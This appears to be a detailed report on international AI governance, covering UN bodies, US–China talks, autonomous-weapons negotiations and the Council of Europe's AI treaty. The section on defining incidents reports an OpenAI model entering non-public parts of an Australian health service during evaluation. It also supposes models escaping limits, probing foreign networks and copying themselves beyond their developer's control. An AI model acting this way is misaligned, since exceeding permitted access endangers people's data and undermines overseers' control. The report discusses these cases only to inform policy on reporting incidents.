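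Cooperation weakened after Donald Trump returned to the American presidency in January 2025. At the Paris summit that February, China, India and the EU's members signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. They had different reasons, which a list of signatories would not show. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

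The United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia all signed the declaration from the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration covers seven themes, including access to computing resources, skills, science and trustworthy AI, and the initiatives attached to it are voluntary. At the summit, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His statement did not contradict the declaration, which contained no call for such governance. The declaration received about three times as many endorsements as the Bletchley Declaration, partly because India invited more countries and partly because the text contained little that a government might refuse.

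### The scientific panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN's two new bodies on AI originated in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital policy that member states adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. When the Assembly met to appoint the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States asked for a vote and lost by 117 to 2. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the appointments, as did China and Russia. Another 72 member states did not vote.

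The vote was an unusually clear defeat for the United States, but the other governments had not voted for regulation. They could support the panel and still reject any rule based on its findings. Tanner and colleagues note that the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its work.

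The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations in which governments ranked capacity-building first and most other groups ranked safety first. This may be because a ministry in a country with few data centres has to find money for training and computing power, while a campaign group can concentrate on the harm AI might do. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly. Submissions were voluntary, so they do not show how all 193 governments would rank capacity-building and safety. An agreement could combine the two by offering computing power and training to countries that accept safety rules.

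The United States sent a White House adviser to Geneva rather than a minister. The EU's representative called for a credible and independent scientific baseline. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and a requirement that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. The Assembly has given the panel a three-year term but has authorised only one more session of the Dialogue.

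UN officials did not expect the process to lead to a treaty soon. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible" and said governments could not create the UN again today. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the ITU, said binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. He expected national rules and company policies to reach users in other countries instead. These officials had heard governments' positions first-hand, but they had a reason to lower expectations of their own organisations.

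Governments made more progress on narrower questions. At their June 2026 summit in Évian, France, where technology executives joined them for lunch, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, committed to safety by design for children and to coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Their texts left out the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's reporting scheme for AI developers, which their digital ministers had updated a month earlier. Few voters would object to protecting children from abuse, whereas reporting by developers affects the companies whose executives attended the lunch.

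### Technical standards instead of treaties

Some officials want to start with technical standards. At the ITU summit that followed the Dialogue, Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standardisation bureau, called them the most practical entry point for cooperation. The ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking large AI models in March 2025, and participants at the 2026 summit began turning it into a shared testing system. They also set up one group on AI in robots and other machines, and another on verifying the identity of AI agents. The second group has the support of Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales, and the French and South Korean governments.

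Standards can favour one country's approach. A test for "safe" models must specify which answers or actions count as failures, and the experts who write it can build in their own government's priorities. Chinese institutions are especially active in this work. A state-backed Chinese academy leads the work on model evaluation, and the group on AI in machines also has Chinese leadership. According to Stokel-Walker, Arnaud Taddei, who chairs a cybersecurity standards group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while Chinese participants had planned and organised themselves. If other governments ignore this work, contracts in countries that use ITU standards may later require Chinese tests.

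### The vote on Russia's draft

In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every member state, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026) gives 42. The higher figure is more plausible because it brings the number of states taking part to 183, and at the same meeting 183 took part in the committee's vote on sandstorms and 184 in its vote on trade.

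Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, which has 13 points and does not cover military uses. It affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss AI and development, and addresses support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

Among the opponents, the United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them equally. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy (probably the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact) before the substantive discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Russia replied that the draft did not duplicate any existing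 process.

None of these governments is known to have objected to the draft's sentence requiring states to respect, protect and promote human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The American resolution that the whole Assembly adopted in March 2024 contains nearly the same sentence. The 57 states that voted no therefore did not reject everything in the text, and some of the 79 that voted yes may have cared little about that sentence.

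Governments' explanations of their votes are often more useful than the vote totals. Mexico voted for the draft but asked other states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for developing countries to take part properly in the second Dialogue. On who should shape AI rules, Zambia may well have been closer to Cuba, which spoke in favour of the draft, than to the other states that abstained.

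States can also vote for reasons unrelated to a resolution's subject. At the same meeting, the United States voted against a resolution on sand and dust storms because it mentioned meetings held in Tehran. Paraguay voted with the United States on both the Russian draft and the scientific panel, perhaps as much out of loyalty to an ally as because of any view on AI.

A vote against a non-binding text is stronger evidence of a government's intentions than a vote for one. A government may support a recommendation without meaning to change anything, because doing so gives up no legal freedom and earns some goodwill. A government that refuses loses that goodwill, so it must expect some benefit from refusing. The United States' opposition to even a panel that gives no policy advice is therefore strong evidence that it would also oppose a UN regulator, while China's support for the panel is much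 weaker evidence that it would accept one.

The margin also matters for any later treaty. The 79 supporters make up 41% of the UN's members and 58% of the states that voted yes or no, which would have fallen short of the two-thirds majority that some Assembly votes require.

### What the main governments want

The American government opposes giving international bodies authority over AI, mainly because it expects to lead the field without them. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, Trump said that AI was "almost completely good" but had some "bad elements" that needed careful management. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he also said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Agency's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci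 düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), instead says he opposed "globalist" regulation. If he objects only to globalist rules, he could still sign strict American ones.

After the Shenzhen summit, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, also argued on security grounds that American laboratories had to stay ahead, because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The government tests models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their new models before release. American officials could share their knowledge of testing with other countries without accepting any international rule.

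China presents the UN as the main channel for governing AI. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated this in September when a reporter asked whether talks with the United States would be a sufficient framework, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The UN suits China partly because the United States has no veto in the General Assembly, where developing countries, many of which want Chinese technology and investment, form a majority. China also has a principled argument, that a body in which every state has a vote can more convincingly claim to speak for the world than a club of rich countries.

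It is less clear how much China would give up for safety. At a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, experts said Chinese policy concentrates on spreading AI through the economy at home and appearing as an open partner abroad. They noted that Chinese law already includes categories of risk from international safety reports, including misuse and malfunction. But they disagreed about whether Chinese leaders would need to see evidence of human-level AI before taking catastrophic risk seriously, or whether recent American models had already begun to change their minds.

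The EU wants common rules partly because it already has its own, and its companies would lose less business to foreign competitors if other countries adopted similar ones. Competition has also affected the EU's own rules. The EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, which makes it harder to persuade others that strict rules cost little. On procedure, the EU defends the bodies the Assembly has already created. It supported the scientific panel against American objections, then joined the United States in opposing a Russian text about the same bodies.

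Russia says that it wants to prevent a few countries and companies from controlling AI. Vesti's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (2026) reports that Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy UN representative, said the states behind its draft resolution wanted to build their digital future free from such control. He described AI as a technology for everyone and said that Western states had tried to stop the resolution. A norm of open access would also help Russia because it has far less computing power than the United States or China, and Western sanctions restrict its access to chips. In 2024, Russia tried to amend the UN agreement that included the Global Digital Compact, but the General Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider its amendment, with many developing countries in the majority.

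Developing countries broadly agree that they want more computing power, training and influence over the rules. In the Second Committee, Cuba argued that they needed a meaningful role in both creating and governing AI. The scientific panel similarly traced inequality in AI to countries' capacity to influence its development as well as their access to it. A country gains only part of what it wants if it can use a foreign chatbot but cannot adapt it to its own languages or inspect how it makes decisions.

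They do not act as a bloc, however, as Mexico's support for the Russian draft, Zambia's abstention and Paraguay's opposition show. Some have joined an American partnership and others a Chinese organisation. The leaders of Rwanda, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo belong to the ITU's commission on AI, which can give them contacts and perhaps investment but has no power to make rules. It is modelled on a commission on broadband that the ITU and UNESCO founded in 2010, though about a quarter of the world's population is still offline.

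### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

In December 2025 the United States launched *Pax Silica*, a partnership to secure the supply of semiconductors, rare earths and other things that AI requires. Its founding declaration is not binding. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Chile and Kazakhstan, joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. At the same summit the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting AI-driven growth.

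China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and the first countries signed its founding agreement a year later. Xi Jinping, China's president, promoted WAICO at the APEC summit in late 2025, when the United States skipped the leaders' sessions. In Shanghai in July 2026, China also published an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security, and a collection of successful AI projects from more than 20 countries.

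| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty that founds an organisation |
| Members | 24 signatories (June 2026) | 29 signatories (July 2026), 38 founding members (November 2026) |
| Main offer | Secure supply chains and access to American technology | Training, cooperation and help in building AI at home |
| Strongest appeal to | Makers of chips, holders of minerals, American allies | Developing countries with little AI industry |

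The Chinese organisation has the stronger legal form, but a treaty that creates an organisation need not limit what its members do with AI. Pax Silica does not set limits on AI either. Its most concrete project so far is a system to certify the origin of chips and minerals and speed them through customs, which the United States will first try in Panama's ports. The State Department has offered between $1 million and $50 million for each of three agreements to develop such work. The United States designed the system for trade, but a government could use records of where chips go to enforce export controls, and perhaps one day to check compliance with an agreement on computing power.

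Experts at the July discussion doubted both initiatives. Several asked what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan, and pointed out that many of its signatories wanted reassurance about access to American AI. The American government had delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which reminded allies that it could cut off their access. The experts thought China had so far helped other countries more by releasing models that anyone can download than through diplomacy. Some companies were already combining American and Chinese models, or switching to Chinese ones because they cost less.

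Some participants also feared that the two groups would encourage governments to see AI as a contest between two camps. Judging by the membership lists, countries do not yet have to choose. Neither group is known to bar its members from joining the other, and a small state may get better terms by keeping both powers interested. Avoiding a choice could become harder if the United States made access to its chips conditional on staying out of Chinese projects.

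### The American and Chinese talks

At the July discussion, experts expected little from the General Assembly unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving freely downloadable models. Two months later, the two governments discussed incidents in bilateral talks.

China and the United States held their first official dialogue on AI under Trump and Xi in September 2026, as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials therefore discussed AI alongside tariffs, which may explain why the treasury secretary has become the main American spokesman on AI. A trade dispute could also interrupt the talks on AI safety.

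Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 September the two governments agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their separate statements, which are almost the same. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue" with the next exchange "in November 2026".

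Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". The White House said that he and Xi had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement does not mention this. Researchers use the term more narrowly, so a Chinese official reading the American text literally could conclude that the AI safety channel does not cover today's models, and an American official could later say the same when convenient. The governments could remove this doubt by listing the kinds of system they mean.

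*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said the United States expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. China's public summary did not mention these topics. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

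Six days after Bessent's speech, the American commerce department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China might see the timing as bad faith. American officials might answer that competition and safety are separate, much as the United States and the Soviet Union discussed nuclear accidents while building more missiles. But chip controls also make it harder to negotiate a limit on computing power, since China has little reason to accept a freeze while the controls hold it back.

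Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day of Trump's speech against regulation. Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against the risks of AI and make sure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese account attributes no remark about AI to Trump. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed to establish minimum guardrails, but did not specify what these were. Bessent later said the leaders had reached an understanding about human involvement in military decisions, but neither his remarks nor the Chinese account confirm an agreement on minimum guardrails.

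Trump's and Xi's positions partly overlap. Trump accepts that AI needs watching, and Xi wants it to drive economic growth. At the same summit, Xi urged countries to use AI to upgrade their industries and promised $20 million for regional cooperation. The two leaders differ mainly on who should set limits. Xi risks little by calling for human control, since he did not propose that foreigners inspect Chinese laboratories.

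It is unclear whether the round of dialogue planned for November took place. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November. A week later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an article by a legal scholar in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described the round as due that month. The officials may have met privately, or the governments may have regarded the leaders' discussion in Shenzhen as the next exchange. No result of a separate round is publicly known. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

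### What counts as an incident

The incident channel is the most specific thing the two governments have agreed on. But public statements do not specify who would staff it, what either government would have to report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent has said only that each government should be able to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models.

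What states would have to report to each other depends on how they define an incident. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If an incident means actual harm to the other country, the United States would have had nothing to report to China, since the service was Australian and the damage was apparently slight. If it means a model acting outside its permitted limits, the United States should have reported the case, because the same behaviour could next affect a Chinese system.

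Freely downloadable models also complicate any duty to report incidents. Suppose criminals in a third country use a Chinese model to attack an American hospital. The Chinese government may learn of the attack only from the news, and it could reasonably deny that it had anything to report. Requiring governments to report only what they know would be fairer, but it would also give them a reason not to find out about incidents.

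Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compared the channel with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He warned that unless the two sides agreed on what should trigger an alert and how to respond, one might mistake a technical failure for an attack. An alert could itself increase that risk. If American officials told China that one of their models had escaped its limits and was probing Chinese networks, the Chinese military would have to decide whether to believe them. Technical details that Chinese experts could check would make the message more convincing, but they might reveal how the model works or which Chinese systems are weak.

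The governments could build on existing definitions. The OECD has a classification of AI incidents, and California requires developers to report incidents in four categories of risk. California and New York have coordinated their definitions so that their reports can be compared. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the United States and China could begin with limited exchanges of technical information that does not expose sensitive details. They might, for example, agree to report any model that copies itself to computers outside its developer's control. That would cover few cases, but officials in both countries could recognise one without first agreeing on what makes AI safe.

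## The talks on autonomous weapons and military AI

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, much longer than they have discussed training runs or chatbots. Nearly all accept that humans should keep control of such weapons, so the talks are the longest-running test of whether states can turn a shared principle about AI into a rule.

An *autonomous weapon* can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. A drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks any it recognises is autonomous, but a guided missile that a soldier fires at one particular tank is not. For decades, some warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a crew might react too slowly. Activists say that in a few conflicts armies have used drones that strike independently, but not yet on a large scale,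 according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### A convention that any party can block

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It is a framework with five protocols, each of which sets rules for one category of weapon (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). A protocol binds only the states that join it. The parties adopted a protocol against blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them, and it had 111 members in May 2026 (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026).

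The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a text that the other 127 support. They held three informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2021 they told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), so the instrument could be either a treaty or a non-binding text.

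A few governments did much of the talking at the March 2026 session. Forty-nine countries spoke, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a page by Automated Decision Research, the research team of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. Russia spoke most often, followed by Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil. Belgium warned the group against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to the peace organisation WILPF.

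The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the agreed elements "a monumental result" when he presented the report to the parties, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had praised the draft in its August *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) for capturing much of the group's discussions. After the final session, the ICRC said the group had failed to agree on specific prohibitions and had only confirmed general principles of the law of war, 日本時事新聞 reports.

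### The vote in the General Assembly

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, can decide by majority. On 29 October 2026 it voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution that called on the convention's parties to move to negotiations on an instrument. According to 日本時事新聞, the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The resolution was only a recommendation, and under the convention either the United States or Russia could block the negotiations alone.

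Campaigners have published several figures lower than the 163 votes, each counting governments that gave a different kind of support. The vote total therefore does not show that 163 governments want a binding treaty.

| States | What they supported | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | Negotiations on an instrument | First Committee vote, October 2026 |
| 130 | A binding instrument, at any time since monitoring began | Automated Decision Research |
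| 98 | A binding instrument, during the November conference | Stop Killer Robots |
| 76 | Negotiations based on the expert group's text | Automated Decision Research |

Sources describe the 98 states differently. The Stop Killer Robots headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts them all as supporters, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes them as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Of the 76 states, 70 are parties to the convention, a majority of its members but far short of consensus.

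### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties hold a review conference every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November after a night of negotiation. 日本時事新聞 compared the main proposals with the decision.

| Proposal or decision | What the expert group would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
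| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Another proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision | An instrument whose legal nature stays open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The parties endorsed the September elements and gave the group two years to turn them into an instrument, so the group now has to write the instrument itself rather than list what it might contain. However, the decision does not contain the word "negotiate". The group must also recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol, and any party can block that recommendation too. The 2028 deadline therefore applies to the group's report and not to a treaty.

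News reports differ on who weakened the outcome. The Associated Press wrote that activists accused both Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, but that advocacy groups complained largely about Russia. The summary of CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames both countries, while Arab News' summary of the same Associated Press story names only Russia. According to 日本時事新聞, the conference's final document records that the parties could not agree on an agenda, rules of procedure or part of the final declaration, but does not identify who objected or why.

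Before the conference, the United States argued in a working paper for a non-binding text. Russia told the September meeting that the expert group should "remain a forum for discussions", and its foreign ministry called restrictions premature. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that Russia blocked the opening session over the EU's right to speak and had the words "prohibitions and restrictions" removed from the mandate. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) presents this as Rauf's personal view. *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites two other organisations that reported Russian objections to procedure, but Rauf is the only source for the claim about the deleted words.

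Both countries therefore opposed a binding mandate, and Russia probably caused most of the procedural trouble. Both also compromised, since the United States had wanted a text that was non-binding from the start and Russia had wanted discussion rather than drafting.

A consensus rule also lets other governments avoid objecting openly when a more vocal state is already doing so. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in September a pro-treaty fund listed India and Israel, alongside the United States and Russia, as key opponents of negotiations. But India was not among the five states that voted no in October.

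### Control, judgement and autonomy

Russia and Austria both support human control, but they disagree about whether it should mean the same thing for every state. Russia said in September that human control is important for complying with the law of war, but that each state should choose the forms it takes. Austria said that humans must always remain in control and warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

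The ICRC and many campaigners call for "meaningful human control". The US Defense Department's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The difference matters most after launch. A commander might send a drone to patrol 50 square kilometres for six hours and attack any enemy radar. The commander has exercised judgement by checking beforehand what else is in the area. But if nobody can recall the drone, it is hard to say that anyone controls it when it attacks in the sixth hour.

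American officials have replied that control can also mean little, because an operator who approves every recommended strike by reflex controls the weapon but exercises little judgement. The expert group's drafts combined the two terms, and in March 2026 the text called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor (2026). Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that delegations had already argued over what that combination meant six months earlier.

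The elements adopted in September are more specific in places. They call on armies to keep weapons under a responsible human chain of command, to limit the type of target and the duration and area of an operation, and to be able to deactivate a weapon where feasible. They also recommend measures against *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's judgement. But the limits only have to be "appropriate", so one army could let a drone search for targets for twenty minutes and another for two days.

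Governments have also disagreed about how autonomous a weapon must be before special rules apply. In 2018 China proposed a definition limited to weapons that operate without human intervention at any stage and that nobody can switch off. Few armies would want such a weapon, so banning it would barely restrict them. France has rejected fully autonomous weapons but has not ruled out partially autonomous ones.

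The September definition is broader than China's. It covers systems that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention and can cause death, even if someone could switch them off. It excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the time. The reference to death was disputed, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* warned that an instrument limited to "lethal" weapons would leave other autonomous weapons unregulated.

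### For and against a binding treaty

*International humanitarian law*, the law of armed conflict, already requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. Russia sees no convincing case for adding to this law, and the United States argued in its working paper that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. According to JURIST, most governments in the talks answer that the people who wrote these laws did not have automated targeting in mind.

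A commander might launch a patrolling drone when an enemy radar stands in an empty field, and three hours later the enemy may have moved the radar next to a school. Everyone agrees that the attack must be proportionate, but existing law does not specify how old the commander's assessment can be when the drone strikes. A treaty could set a time limit or require an operator to check again before the strike.

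The ICRC wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict, and restrict the rest. Supporters want to act before such weapons become cheap and common. Their case is also partly moral. When the UN and the Red Cross called for rules in August, The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quoted a warning that the world was "dangerously close" to crossing a moral red line.

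The United States argued that careful use of autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. This may be true of a drone that recognises tanks more reliably than a tired pilot, but it does not justify weapons whose effects nobody can predict. The United States also argued that governments can update a non-binding text more easily and apply it without waiting for ratification. But it proposed to finish a first version two years after the date by which the seven states wanted a draft protocol, which weakens this second argument.

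A stronger objection is that a protocol would bind only the states that joined it. In 2024 Japan's government said it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement. It also said it wanted effective rules that included countries with advanced technology, rather than legally binding ones. Japan's neighbours help explain its caution, because Russia and North Korea voted against the October resolution and China abstained. A non-binding text would not restrain those countries either, but it would leave Japan freer to respond to them.

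Rauf said that the states most committed to a treaty are increasingly prepared to negotiate one outside the convention if talks there remain blocked. They could then agree on real prohibitions without Russian or American consent, but Russia and the United States would probably not join.

### Military summits and leaders' statements

States have found it hard to agree on non-binding texts too. At the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 states endorsed a call to action, including the United States and China. A similar number endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration. The signatories included the United Kingdom, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. The declaration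 made modest demands, affirming human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encouraging clear chains of command.

The two powers have been more willing to make statements to each other. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then the American president, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. It is fairly clear because it covers a single decision, but it does not restrict AI in the early-warning systems a president would use to judge whether an attack was under way.

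The understanding between Trump and Xi is broader and much less clear. Scott Bessent described it in a television interview on 20 November 2026, as the Geneva talks entered their last night. AsiaOne reported that he first said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without human involvement.

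The first version would require a person to take part in every drone strike, while the last would let a general order an offensive and leave thousands of individual strikes to machines. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since an officer who receives a notification is arguably involved. Neither government has explained what counts as a major action, whether cyberattacks are included, or how the understanding relates to the 2024 statement.

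### Checking control at the moment of use

Human control of a drone is harder to verify than a count of missiles, because it depends on the drone's software and on what an operator does in a few seconds. A drone might need an operator's approval for each strike while its radio link works, and choose targets itself once the enemy jams the link. Inspectors who examined it in a hangar might learn that it could attack without approval, but not whether it had ever done so. After a strike, the army could produce a log of the operator's approval, but it would have had time to alter the log, and it would have good reason not to show a rival how its weapons choose targets.

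Even an accurate log might not settle the matter. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 cited intelligence officers who said that some of them had spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system marked as a target in Gaza. Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants. If the report is right, a log would show that a person approved every target, even when the approval was hasty.

Rules about targets would be easier to check than rules about control. ICRC (2026) proposed limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. Investigators could see from the site of a strike whether the target was a radar or a group of people. To prove a violation, though, they would still have to show that no operator had chosen the target. They could also test whether a captured drone shuts itself down after a set time, but its owner could remove that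 limit from the rest of the fleet with a software update.

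## How binding agreements on AI are drafted

The UN's talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for twelve years without producing a treaty. The Council of Europe negotiated its treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, in only about two years, and its ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024. The Council's task was easier because China, Russia and India took no part, but negotiators still had to soften several of the most demanding provisions before the largest participants would sign.

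### Who wrote the Framework Convention

All 46 member states of the Council of Europe could vote in the committee that negotiated its AI treaty. The European Commission, the EU's executive, spoke for the 27 that belong to the EU. Eleven other governments took part without a vote. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety* lists them as the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See, Israel, Australia, Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay.

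In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) reconstructed the negotiations from documents and seven interviews, and concluded that the European Commission and the United States dominated them. The Commission slowed the talks in 2022 because the EU was still writing its AI Act and had not yet given the Commission a mandate to negotiate. Serious bargaining lasted only from spring 2023 to March 2024.

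Another 68 people represented civil society, universities and industry. They could speak in the full committee, but governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text, partly to save time and partly because negotiating positions had leaked. Campaigners protested against this. Companies had less reason to object, and their attendance dropped considerably after a working draft came out in July 2023. According to Hoxtell, companies had realised early on that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them.

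### Duties and reports

The treaty requires each party to take measures on dignity and autonomy, equality, privacy, transparency and oversight, accountability, and reliability. It also provides for remedies when a system harms someone. For example, if a city's software wrongly refuses a tenant housing benefit, the tenant should be able to get enough information to contest the decision and to complain to a public authority. But a government must provide these remedies only to the extent that its other international obligations already require them and its legal system allows them.

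Many of the treaty's duties begin with the phrase "adopt or maintain", so a government can comply by keeping laws it already has. The treaty does not prohibit any use of AI, but it requires each party to assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. If two governments assessed the same face recognition system, one could ban it and the other could buy it, and both would have complied.

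Each party's first report is due within two years of joining. A conference of the parties will decide what the reports contain, under rules it must adopt by consensus, so one government could hold out for very short reports. Hoxtell expects the countries that ratify first to set the precedent, and notes that demanding reporting requirements might deter others from joining.

### What the exemptions bought

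The negotiators disagreed most about companies and national security. In each dispute, a participant whose signature the others wanted refused the stricter option.

| Issue | Stricter option | Who resisted it | Final text | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | The treaty's duties cover them by default | United States, backed by the UK, Canada and Japan | Each party chooses how to address risks from companies | All four signed, none has ratified |
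| National security | The treaty covers it | European Commission | Parties may exempt it | The EU signed and ratified |
| Early research | Clear duties from the design stage | Most governments | Mostly exempt until a system is available for use | Not traceable to any one signature |

American negotiators said from the start that they could accept binding rules for public agencies and their contractors but not for other companies. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so President Biden's administration had little authority to promise more. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a party opted out. Hoxtell describes the result as an American victory that exempts companies unless a party opts in. The treaty's wording is somewhat stricter, since every party must address the risks that companies create and can choose only the means. But a government could argue that a voluntary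 scheme is enough, and it can change its choice at any time.

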